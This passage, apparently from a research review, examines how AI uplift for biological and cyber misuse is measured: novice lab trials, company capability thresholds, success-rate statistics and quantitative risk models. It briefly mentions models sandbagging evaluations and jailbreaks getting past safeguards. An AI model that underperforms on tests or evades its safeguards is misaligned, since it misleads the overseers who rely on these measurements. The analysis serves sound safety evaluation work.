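METR notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Trials of written work fit that score better than the laboratory results do. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). CSIS describes another study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure. If 10% of people succeeded with the internet alone, about 34% would succeed with the model.

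The computer-based study also found that models alone often did better than novices using them. The novices were in effect a weak part of the scaffold. The size of the gap is uncertain because one group of only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks.

Anthropic ran a similar comparison with PhD biologists and Mythos Preview. Each participant had 16 hours to write a procedure that could fail in 18 critical ways. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and their procedures were significantly better than those of the six people with only the internet. Five runs of the model alone averaged 4.0. Nobody produced a complete procedure. People with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while an earlier group with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. It seems unlikely that the newer model was less helpful. The Opus 4.6 group had three days rather than four to complete their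 16 hours, and with ten people in each group, a few weaker participants could account for much of the difference.

Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger trial for Amazon, in which 527 non-experts planned attacks, 139 of them in the biology part. They found no material uplift in biology. Their strict test counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for plans revised with the model's help. If a real effect had a 60% chance of passing each comparison independently, it would pass both only 36% of the time. However, they found material uplift in planning radiological attacks with the same test, so it could detect a large enough effect.

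The answer also depends on the baseline. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, which makes a model look more helpful than a comparison with today's tools would. In November, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small trial in which novices planned an attack with either Beam or Kimi K3. That comparison suits a developer who wants to know what its own release would add. The result was not statistically significant and included one large outlier, yet the report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The comparison alone can't establish this, because both models might help equally, so the conclusion has to rest on how poor the plans were.

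### How long a trial result lasts

Hong and colleagues' participants received GPT-5 on day 28 of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so newer models were already replacing the ones under test during the trial. The paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. Models' hacking ability, as measured on The Last Ones, rose sharply over the next five months. That progress may not carry over to laboratory help, but six months is long enough for the tested models to fall well behind.

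Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the trial participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One of the harder tasks began with a choice that people could make entirely at a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that poor lab skills were the problem. The notebooks showed, however, that only 29 people had used a workable choice in their final attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate implied by the original count.

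The models had often given wrong advice at that stage. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written requests. If all 60 people who reached the choice had chosen correctly and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the laboratory work.

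Researchers disagree about how much protection inexperience offers. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, warn against relying on it because they think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. In the internet group, 55% learned to grow cells without a teacher, which supports their view, but 6.6% finished all three core tasks, which suggests that combining several such skills is still hard.

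Rereading conversations is an easy way to update an old trial, but it measures only the quality of the advice. It would take another trial to find out whether people would ignore better advice, or trust the model more and ask better questions. The internet-only results should go out of date more slowly than the others, though researchers who reused them would be comparing people recruited in different years.

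### Differences between people

Like a model's average over many tasks, a 5% success rate among novices can hide large differences between individuals. To allow for them, researchers can write the chance of success for person i on task j in terms of its log-odds, the logarithm of P/(1 − P):

log-odds = a_j + u_i + b_j × m_i

Here a_j is how easy the task is, u_i is how far the person's skill is above or below average, b_j is how much the model helps on that task, and m_i is 1 if the person has the model and 0 if not. This is close to the item response formula, with a person again as the test-taker.

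Suppose an average novice succeeds 5% of the time, and skill varies between novices with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds. A novice one standard deviation above average would succeed 19% of the time, and one two standard deviations above would succeed 51% of the time. About one novice in 40 is at least that skilled. A model that doubles the odds of success raises the average novice from 5% to about 10%, and the novice two standard deviations above average from 51% to 68%. In this example, the novice's skill matters more than whether they have the model.

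The spread of u describes variation between people. It is aleatory for anyone who doesn't know which person will try, and recruiting more participants would measure the spread more precisely without shrinking it. Uncertainty about b is epistemic, and a larger trial would reduce it, but no number of participants would remove the uncertainty about b for next year's model.

Researchers can estimate u only if they observe the same person on more than one task or attempt. Hong and colleagues could include it in their later analysis because each participant could work on up to five tasks. But each person went through the eight weeks only once, so we can't tell from the trial how often a particular novice would finish the whole sequence if they repeated it.

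Another method is to compare people with themselves. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, one group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day, which cancels out lasting differences in skill. But no group revised its plans without a model, so the figures for revised plans probably include some benefit from the extra day of work.

### Would better users close the gap?

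A user's skill is part of elicitation, so part of the elicitation gap in an uplift trial comes from the participants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In its report on Mythos 5, Anthropic says that in its chemistry tests the model was more helpful to users who had more expertise and were better at drawing out its abilities. Its September report on Mythos 5.1 adds that users who know how to challenge the model catch more of its errors, while others carry them forward.

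The 2025 laboratory trial offers less support. Everyone, including the internet group, had four hours of training in using models, so the trial can't show what the training added. People who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 2.73, which is consistent with a sizeable benefit or none. Heavy use also isn't the same as skilled use, since someone who is stuck may send the most messages.

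Anthropic came closer to testing skilled use by pairing PhD biologists with experts in using language models. Their task was to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three teams without a relevant specialist beat all three teams that had one, which would happen by luck one time in five if specialists made no difference. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the teams with specialists scored slightly higher, though the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. These exercises suggest that a skilled operator can make up for much missing knowledge. But every team had both a model and an operator, so the exercises don't separate the operator's contribution from the model's.

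A trial could measure how much training matters by randomly assigning novices to use the internet alone, a model, or a model after several weeks of training with it. Repeating the trial with a newer model would show whether training still matters as models get better at handling vague requests. If it no longer did, the gap between untrained participants and skilled users would narrow.

Even well-trained volunteers would differ from a determined attacker. Hong and colleagues' participants had at most 156 hours and could not study the tasks at home, while an attacker could continue for a year. The trial also counted 25 of the 153 participants as failures because they left early or missed too many sessions. But it gave participants an equipped laboratory and set the tasks separately, while an attacker would have to obtain everything and make the stages work together. If novices finished the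 laboratory work 5% of the time without a model and 10% with one, but only one in five could get that far, their overall chances would be 1% and 2%. The ratio between those chances would stay at 2 only if the model gave no help with the earlier stages.

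## How do companies and regulators decide that a threshold has been crossed?

Evidence about a model's capability is usually a rate with a wide margin of error, such as three completed attacks in ten or four successful novices in 77. So far, companies decide for themselves whether that evidence means a model needs stronger safeguards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's risk assessments. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which top management can approve or reject. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it breaks its own safety policy, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, but Anterola and colleagues point out that the state sets no common threshold for all companies.

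### What the thresholds specify

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second if it lets a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred or so specialists who could otherwise do the work. Anthropic doesn't specify how often the team would have to succeed.

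Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research comes closer to a measurement. It is met if the company's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It is also met if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of automation, with further acceleration likely. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" this doubling, which no test of a single model could establish. The company has revised the wording twice since February and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

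OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability, High and Critical, in yes-or-no terms. For biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, but OpenAI still applied the 2025 wording to its main decision in September.

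In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which Anterola and colleagues examine, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Deciding whether a model meets this definition requires testing it and estimating how many attackers there are and how much damage they would do. The same model can therefore be rated High by OpenAI and still fall below Google DeepMind's threshold.

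| Threshold | What triggers it | Budget | Assumed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Capability | None | People with basic technical training |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | Capability | Millions of dollars for the team | A team with recent PhDs |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Capability, or the pace of progress | Within a factor of five of staff costs | Not applicable |
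| OpenAI, biology (High) | Capability | None | Novices with basic technical training |
| OpenAI, hacking (Critical) | Capability | None | None |
| Google DeepMind, hacking | Outcome | None | None |

None of the six specifies a success rate, a number of attempts or a token budget. The companies also use different baselines for uplift. Anthropic compares with the best models of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Google with no generative AI. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the comparison group had the internet of 2025, which matches none of these baselines exactly.

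The European Union asks more about how companies test. Developers can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, whose safety chapter dates from July 2025. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to guard against sandbagging, for example by adjusting computation, scaffolds and tools or by fine-tuning. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of potential misusers and the tools that ordinary users will have. They must also give testers enough computation for long and repeated runs. These commitments address much of what makes test results too low, but the Code sets no figures for them. Companies define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and leave a safety margin. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover the Code and California's law, and kept its Preparedness Framework for its own decisions.

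The review of twelve companies' policies found the same vagueness in late 2025. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable definition.

### Three decisions

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach Critical. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

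The evidence included both test scores and demonstrations. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public between June and August. On this test, Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, with far fewer tokens, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

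OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts the expert assessments involved, but this matters less than it would for The Last Ones. An attacker can reuse a working exploit on every computer that runs the same software until the maker fixes the flaw, so an exploit that took 100 attempts to find is nearly as useful as one that took a single attempt. Breadth was harder to judge, because the threshold requires "many" critical systems and the expert assessments covered one browser and one operating system. A list of the targets tried and the targets broken would have helped with that, but a success rate wouldn't have.

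Anthropic based its latest decision on quite different evidence. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the company's share-offering documents. On 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for automated research, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in its assessment of Mythos 5.2, it had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the one on 10 November was about the company's progress and the earlier one was about a single model.

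In August, Anthropic had estimated from early indicators that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR, which read an unredacted version of the report, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Nobody can measure the speed of AI research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so on those figures the yes-or-no answer depended on rounding and judgement.

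A speed-up can be measured only after the research has happened. Allowing decisions based on expectations partly solves this problem, but those decisions are harder to check. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected speed-up, and that METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts because of redactions.

The decision also matters less than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The current policy separates the company's own plans, such as recording and analysing all critical AI-development work, from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't promise to follow alone.

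In 2025, Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an "alert threshold" for hacking but not the capability level itself. Google sets the alert threshold below the capability level to get an early warning. It responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

### How much margin

The case for a safety margin is that tests miss things and models improve between tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy set the margin at a factor of six in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The company was to design its tests to give warning while a model was still that far below the danger level.

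Anthropic dropped the figure from its October 2024 policy because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support one. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) records that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on experience and rough predictions instead. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step.

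A fixed buffer would also give less warning if AI progress sped up. To illustrate its research threshold, Anthropic supposes that effective compute normally grows ninefold over some period, and would grow 81-fold in the same period if the pace of progress doubled. If that period is a year, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months at the normal pace and five at the doubled pace. A company that wants a constant amount of warning would therefore have to widen the buffer.

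Companies now tend to leave a margin for error by acting before they are sure a threshold has been crossed, as OpenAI did with its August announcement about Astra. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its research threshold, but found that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. When a model is suspected of sandbagging, OpenAI allows its staff to replace the test score with a conservative upper bound, but does not specify how far above the score that bound should be.

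Adopting safeguards when a company is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold works best if the safeguards are easy to adopt. If the company would have to halt development, it has a strong incentive to conclude that the model is below the threshold.

### One completion of The Last Ones

Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger that an outsider could check. A company would run its model on The Last Ones with a fixed scaffold, a budget of 100 million tokens and a number of attempts announced in advance. The model would need stronger safeguards if its completion rate were distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval was above zero. This is the lowest of several proposed thresholds, with higher ones for finding new flaws and for breaking into hardened networks. Crossing it should prompt scrutiny, but the company would still decide separately about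 release.

They considered a cut-off such as a 5% success rate and rejected it, partly because no model released before 2026 had completed the range, so a first completion marks a real change in what models can do. They also argue that a boundary at zero is harder to dispute than one at 5%, because anyone choosing 5% would have to explain why it shouldn't be 4% or 10%. In their view, OpenAI and AISI each recognised an important change with the first models to complete the range, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

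That last reason is weaker than it looks. OpenAI began treating a model as High for hacking in February 2026, two months before any model completed The Last Ones. GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released that February, failed all ten attempts at it. Evidently, OpenAI's threshold was either more sensitive than this test or based on something else.

The bigger problem is statistical. Anterola and colleagues use the lower bound so that the result won't depend on "a single noisy draw", but the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is above zero whenever there is at least one success and exactly zero when there are none. For one success in ten it is 0.25%, and for one in 50 it is 0.05%. So the interval has no effect, and the rule amounts to "at least one success in n attempts", which depends on a single draw whenever the success rate is low.

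The chance of triggering the rule is then the familiar chance of success within n attempts:

| True success rate | 10 attempts | 20 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 30% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A model with a true success rate of 5% will probably not trigger the rule if its developer announces ten attempts, but very likely will if the developer announces 50. Kimi K3 completed the range once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, a second set of ten attempts would have a 35% chance of producing no completions, and the same model would then need no extra safeguards.

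Fixing n in advance keeps a developer from ending the tests early while the results are favorable, but the choice of n still determines which success rates the rule is likely to catch. With ten attempts, the rule catches a model half the time if its success rate is 6.7%. With 50 attempts, it does so at a rate of 1.4%. Anterola and colleagues wanted to avoid defending a particular rate, but they would have to defend a number of attempts instead.

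Requiring the lower bound to exceed some positive rate would make the interval affect the decision, but the rule could miss models that sometimes succeed. If the bound had to exceed 1%, a model would need two completions in ten attempts, and one with a true rate of 5% would trigger the rule only 9% of the time. Developers would also have a reason to test as little as possible, because small samples give low lower bounds.

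It seems better to use the upper bound and put the burden of proof on the developer. For example, a model could need stronger safeguards unless its developer shows, with 95% confidence, that its success rate is below 5%. That takes 59 attempts without a completion, or 93 attempts with only one. Ten failures would not be enough, because they are compatible with a rate of 26%. A developer that wants to avoid the safeguards would then have a reason to test more. At $429 each, the median cost of a GPT-6 Astra attempt on Zero Energy, 59 attempts would cost about $25,000, which is little for a company that trains such models. However, this rule would cause more false alarms. A model with a true rate of 1% would have a 45% chance of completing the range at least once in 59 attempts, and its developer would have to pay for more attempts to clear it.

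Both versions still depend on the token budget. If the budget is fixed at 100 million tokens, the rule would pass a model that needs 150 million, even if the model always succeeds with that many.

### For and against a yes-or-no rule

A success under a rule like "one completion" is easy to verify. An auditor only has to read the log of the successful attempt and check that the model wasn't given the answer. To verify a claimed rate of 2%, the auditor must also confirm that the company reported every attempt and properly elicited the model's abilities. A model that types random commands would almost never complete 32 steps, so the one-completion rule should rarely cause false alarms, apart from accidents such as a leaked solution or a fault in the simulated network.

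A yes-or-no rule can also include a safety margin. Its designers can base it on an easier task than the one they fear, as Anterola and colleagues do by choosing an undefended network and Google does with its alert threshold. The designers don't need to estimate a success rate, but they do need some idea of how much harder the dangerous task is.

The rule treats very different models alike. Kimi K3 succeeded in one attempt out of ten and the best American models of July in six and seven, yet all of them count as having crossed the threshold. A scale with more levels would separate them. The difference matters less if an attacker can retry freely, since a model with a 10% success rate has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. But if failures alert the defenders, a model that succeeds 70% of the time is much more dangerous, and a rule that requires only one completion doesn't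 capture this.

One objection to using success rates is that any cut-off is arbitrary. Basing the cut-off on a particular kind of attacker partly answers this. If the concern is someone who can make 60 attempts on an unmonitored network, a 5% success rate already gives that person a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so the threshold should be well below 5%. If defenders would notice the third failed attempt, a much higher threshold might be acceptable. Someone still has to justify the figure of 60, but evidence about attackers could support or undermine it, unlike the phrase "reasonably hardened targets".

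Precision is a harder problem. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could still be above or below a 20% cut-off. Measuring a rate near 30% to within five percentage points takes about 320 attempts. For hacking, running that many is mostly a matter of money, and in many cases it will be clear much sooner which side of the cut-off the model is on.

Both kinds of rule fail when elicitation is poor. A bad scaffold can lower a model's measured success rate from 30% to 5%, or from 5% to zero, while the developer complies fully with its own policy. The Code of Practice's requirement that testers match realistic attackers is meant to address this problem, but to enforce it, someone outside the company would have to repeat the tests with a better scaffold. Anterola and colleagues note that no existing body has the power to compel such audits for a threshold shared across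 companies.

For biological weapons, measuring a success rate at a stated level of effort is barely practical. Detecting a doubling of a novice's 6.6% chance of success would take about 500 people and many weeks of laboratory work, by which time the company would have newer models to assess. A yes-or-no demonstration is no easier, because nobody should complete one. Companies therefore rely on written tests, small trials and expert opinion. In its current policy, Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether a threshold has been passed, and that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

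## Should a risk model treat capability as a yes-or-no input or as a success rate?

A company applying a threshold only needs to know whether its model crosses it, but a risk model has to multiply numbers. Researchers have included capability in that calculation either as a yes-or-no input or as a success rate.

In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the risk assessments of the nuclear and aerospace industries to AI. Their formula, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) quote it in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, is

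P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if misused)

For the first factor, the capability either exists or doesn't, and the probability expresses how unsure the assessor is. If an assessor puts the three factors at 50%, 20% and 10%, the estimated chance of the scenario is 1%.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the framework gives risk levels in bands, with stated assumptions, rather than exact probabilities. If the bands are coarse, success rates of 30% and 60% will often lead to the same risk level, so a yes-or-no gate may lose little information.

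A success rate belongs in the formula's later factors, not in P(capability exists). Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, so the capability to finish it exists. The 30% is part of the last factor, the chance that misuse leads to harm. Entering it as P(capability exists) caps the chance of harm at 30% however often attackers try, even though 20 attempts at a 30% success rate would almost certainly include a success (99.9%). The rate also affects the middle factor, since more people will probably misuse something that works more often.

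### From benchmark scores to success rates

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, uses success rates throughout. Its companion paper, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covers nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one, the expected loss in a year is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × P(an attempt succeeds) × damage per success

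The paper works through one case in detail, in which small criminal groups break into small and medium-sized firms and demand a ransom. It assumes that, without AI, 10 groups make 200 attempts each, with a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million of damage per success. That comes to 128 successes and about $102 million in damage a year. The 6.4% comes from multiplying the estimated chances of getting through each step, such as 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code and 65% for spreading to other machines.

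SaferAI then needed to know how these numbers change when the criminals have AI. No data link a test score to a criminal's success rate, so it approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate the link for the ransomware case only. For each factor, they considered five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. They assumed that a given task was the hardest an AI model could solve, then estimated the probability that a criminal group with that model would get through the step.

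With ten factors, each expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop run by skilled forecasters, and estimated everything again. Some thought an AI that could do hours of trial and error would help intruders spread through a network, while others thought the trial and error would set off alarms. One expert, apparently ignoring the no-AI baseline, gave a figure only a third of it.

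For the other eight kinds of attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five different experts. On the ransomware case, its probabilities were close to the human experts', but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's, so the results for those eight attacks may be much too low.

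In the simulated experts' estimates, the most likely value for the chance of breaking in rose from 60% without AI to 66% with the best AI of autumn 2025, and to 77% with an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. A yes-or-no input can't easily represent this increase, because the criminals could already break in without AI.

### Are repeated attempts counted twice or missed?

SaferAI's calculation still contains a yes-or-no input. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues treat the AI as able to solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten, and ask experts to assume that it mostly fails at harder tasks. This rounds the AI's success rate on each task to yes or no, which the experts then convert back into a success rate for each step of the attack.

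Under this rule, Mythos Preview counts as unable to solve The Last Ones. The rounding also hides the effect of retrying, since a task that an AI solves 10% of the time counts as a "no".

Murray and colleagues placed the best AI of autumn 2025 on the scale using published scores from two benchmarks, which counted attempts differently. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a single-attempt success rate of 55% on the 37 puzzles it tried. The researchers adjusted this to 48% of all 42 puzzles, then assumed the model could reliably solve the easiest 48%.

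The model actually succeeded about 99% of the time on easy puzzles, 50% on medium ones and 14% on hard ones. The 50% is an average, so it doesn't show how many more medium puzzles the model would solve with further attempts. The calculation therefore leaves out whatever an attacker gains by trying again.

BountyBench, a set of real software flaws, errs in the other direction. Its published results for OpenAI's o3 counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, so a task that o3 could solve 30% of the time had a 66% chance of counting as solved. SaferAI acknowledges that this slightly overstates the AI's ability. An expert who also allowed for criminals retrying would count the benefit of retries twice.

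Converting the score to a difficulty level probably introduced a bigger error. SaferAI ranked 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, and o3 solved five of them, numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so SaferAI credited o3 with the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, and not the 14th, which set the level for the simulated experts' estimates. The paper calls the procedure imperfect and notes that the real model failed some "easier" tasks and solved some harder ones.

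The paper counts an attempt each time a group launches an exploit against a particular vulnerable system, so the 200 attempts a year are mostly attacks on different firms and are separate from the attempts in either benchmark. Retries during one attack belong in the probability of success at each step. The paper's notes on running malicious code mention that an attacker could switch techniques after a failure, but the experts had to allow for retries in their heads. It would be clearer to use single-attempt success rates from both benchmarks and state how many tries an attacker gets at each step.

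### Two cases with the same average

Suppose an assessor knows that an AI model succeeds at a certain attack 10% of the time. Call this case A. In case B, the assessor thinks there is an even chance that the model succeeds 20% of the time or that it can never succeed, perhaps because one step is beyond it. The average success rate is 10% in both cases, and over 20 attempts the assessor expects two successes in both. The chance of at least one success is very different:

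Case A: 1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

Case B: ½ × (1 − 0.8^20) + ½ × 0 = 49%

In case B, the average of two successes comes from about four if the model can do the attack and none if it can't.

The distinction doesn't matter for a single attempt, or for the expected loss if every success does separate damage. At $1 million per success, the expected loss is $2 million in both cases. The distinction matters when the first success does most of the harm, as when an intruder needs to steal a secret only once. If the first success costs $100 million and later ones cost nothing, the expected loss is $88 million in case A and $49 million in case B.

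Case B is more dangerous in other respects, however. The chance of five or more successes in 20 attempts is 19% in case B, compared with 4% in case A. If ten attackers make 20 attempts each, the chance that none of them ever succeeds is less than one in a billion in case A but 50% in case B, where the attackers all depend on the same unknown fact. The chance that all ten succeed at least once is also higher in case B, at 45% compared with 27%. An insurer who covered all ten victims in case B would face many claims or none, and adding more customers would not spread the risk.

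In case B, the model either can do the attack or can't, and testing can show which. In case A, the assessor already knows the success rate, and no test will show which attempts will succeed.

### Chance, ignorance and variation

A risk model therefore needs to record both how uncertain an input is and why. The uncertainty may come from chance (aleatory) or from ignorance (epistemic). Capability inputs also differ from one target to another, and the model should record this variation separately.

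| Input | Type | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one attempt succeeds, at a known success rate | Chance | Nothing |
| The success rate under a fixed test protocol | Ignorance | More test attempts |
| The best performance anyone could elicit | Ignorance | More and better elicitation |
| Whether any workable route to the goal exists | Ignorance | One success settles it, while failures only make it less likely |
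| Differences between targets | Variation | Nothing, though a survey could measure them |

Variation between targets can look exactly like case B. Suppose an AI model succeeds 20% of the time against half of all company networks and never against the other half. An attacker who makes 20 attempts at one randomly chosen network has a 49% chance of getting in. An attacker who makes one attempt at each of 20 randomly chosen networks has an 88% chance of getting into at least one. Changing targets helps here because each new network has its own 50% chance of being vulnerable. It doesn't help in case B, where the model may be unable to attack any network successfully.

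SaferAI asked its simulated experts for the average success rate across attackers and targets of differing strength. That average suits a forecast of total losses from attacks on many firms, but it would mislead a single firm that expected repeated attacks. For that firm's owner, much of the variation is uncertainty about whether the network is one of the vulnerable ones, which an inspection could reveal.

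Variation also makes it risky to multiply the chances of separate steps. Suppose an attacker gets through each of an attack's nine steps 90% of the time at weakly defended firms and 50% of the time at strongly defended ones. If the two kinds of firm are equally common, the average is 70% per step. Multiplying nine of these averages gives 4%, but the true chance of success at a random firm is 19%, because most successes happen at weakly defended firms, where every step is easier. Murray and colleagues try to avoid this error by asking experts for the chance of each step given success at the one before. The experts then have to remember that an intruder who has got that far is probably inside a weakly defended firm.

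The input most like the gate in Wisakanto and colleagues' formula is whether a workable route exists. SaferAI's calculations treat the chosen steps as the only way to succeed. Engineers usually add a "leak" term for routes nobody thought of, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. Another possible gate is whether criminals can get past a model's safeguards. The cyber paper suggests including a probability for this but leaves it out because jailbreaks still worked on leading models when SaferAI wrote the paper. If safeguards did hold, they would probably block many attackers at once, which would again make successes cluster.

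### Carrying both kinds of uncertainty

In 1981, the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed "probability of frequency", a way to keep chance and ignorance separate in one calculation. The frequency is how often something would happen if the same situation occurred many times, whether or not anyone could repeat it. The probability is how strongly the assessor believes in each possible frequency. Suppose that in case A the assessor is certain the frequency is 10%, and in case B the assessor gives a 50% probability each to frequencies of 20% and zero.

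The assessor finds the chance of at least one success in several attempts by averaging the formula for repeated attempts over the possible success rates, as an evaluator averages it over tasks of differing difficulty.

Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts give a smoother spread of possible rates. If an assessor considered every success rate equally likely before the test, their average estimate is now 33%. If the rate were exactly 33%, ten more attempts would have a 1.7% chance of all failing. Averaged over the whole spread, that chance is 5.5%, about three times as high, because the true rate might be much lower than 33%.

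A best guess with a range around it can represent the assessor's uncertainty about Mythos Preview reasonably well, but it represents case B badly. An expert who believes in case B sees a 50% chance that the capability exists and a 20% success rate if it does. This expert has no sensible best guess, because they are certain that the average, 10%, is wrong. The gate is useful here, and a risk model can multiply the 50% by the 20% as long as it applies the 50% once and the 20% to every attempt.

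SaferAI's calculation includes uncertainty about the expected yearly loss, but not the random variation in actual losses from year to year. It repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values and records the expected yearly loss. Each round uses values from only one expert, so the results reflect that some experts are more pessimistic than others about every factor. For the ransomware case with the best AI of autumn 2025, 90% of the results based on simulated experts' estimates fell between about $9 million and $1.7 billion a year.

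Leaving out chance does little harm for ransomware. With 2,000 attempts and a 6.4% success rate, the number of successes would typically differ from the expected 128 by about 11, which is trivial compared with a range that wide. Chance matters much more for rare attacks. Suppose a state sabotages a power grid on average once in ten years, at a cost of $5 billion. The expected loss is $500 million a year, but about nine years in ten would have no loss, and the rest would have a loss of $5 billion or more. A regulator who wanted the probability of losing more than $1 billion in a year could not get it from the expected loss alone.

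The solution is to simulate in two loops, which Murray and colleagues mention but leave for later. The outer loop draws values for the unknown facts, such as whether a route exists and what the success rate is. The inner loop holds those values fixed and simulates a year of attempts many times. In case B, half of the outer draws would give years with no successes, and the other half years with about four successes per 20 attempts. Drawing afresh for every attempt whether the model can do the attack would merge the loops and turn case B into case A.

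### What ten test attempts do to the estimate

Before anyone tests the model in case B, the chance of at least one success in 20 real attempts is 49%. Suppose testers make ten attempts under the same conditions as the attackers. If any of the ten succeeds, the assessor knows that the model can do the attack at the 20% rate, and the chance of at least one success in the 20 real attempts rises to 99%. The testers have a 45% chance of getting at least one success.

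If all ten fail, the calculation from the earlier discussion of likelihood ratios applies. A model with a 20% success rate would fail ten times in a row 10.7% of the time, and a model that can't do the attack would always fail. The probability that the model can do it therefore falls from 50% to

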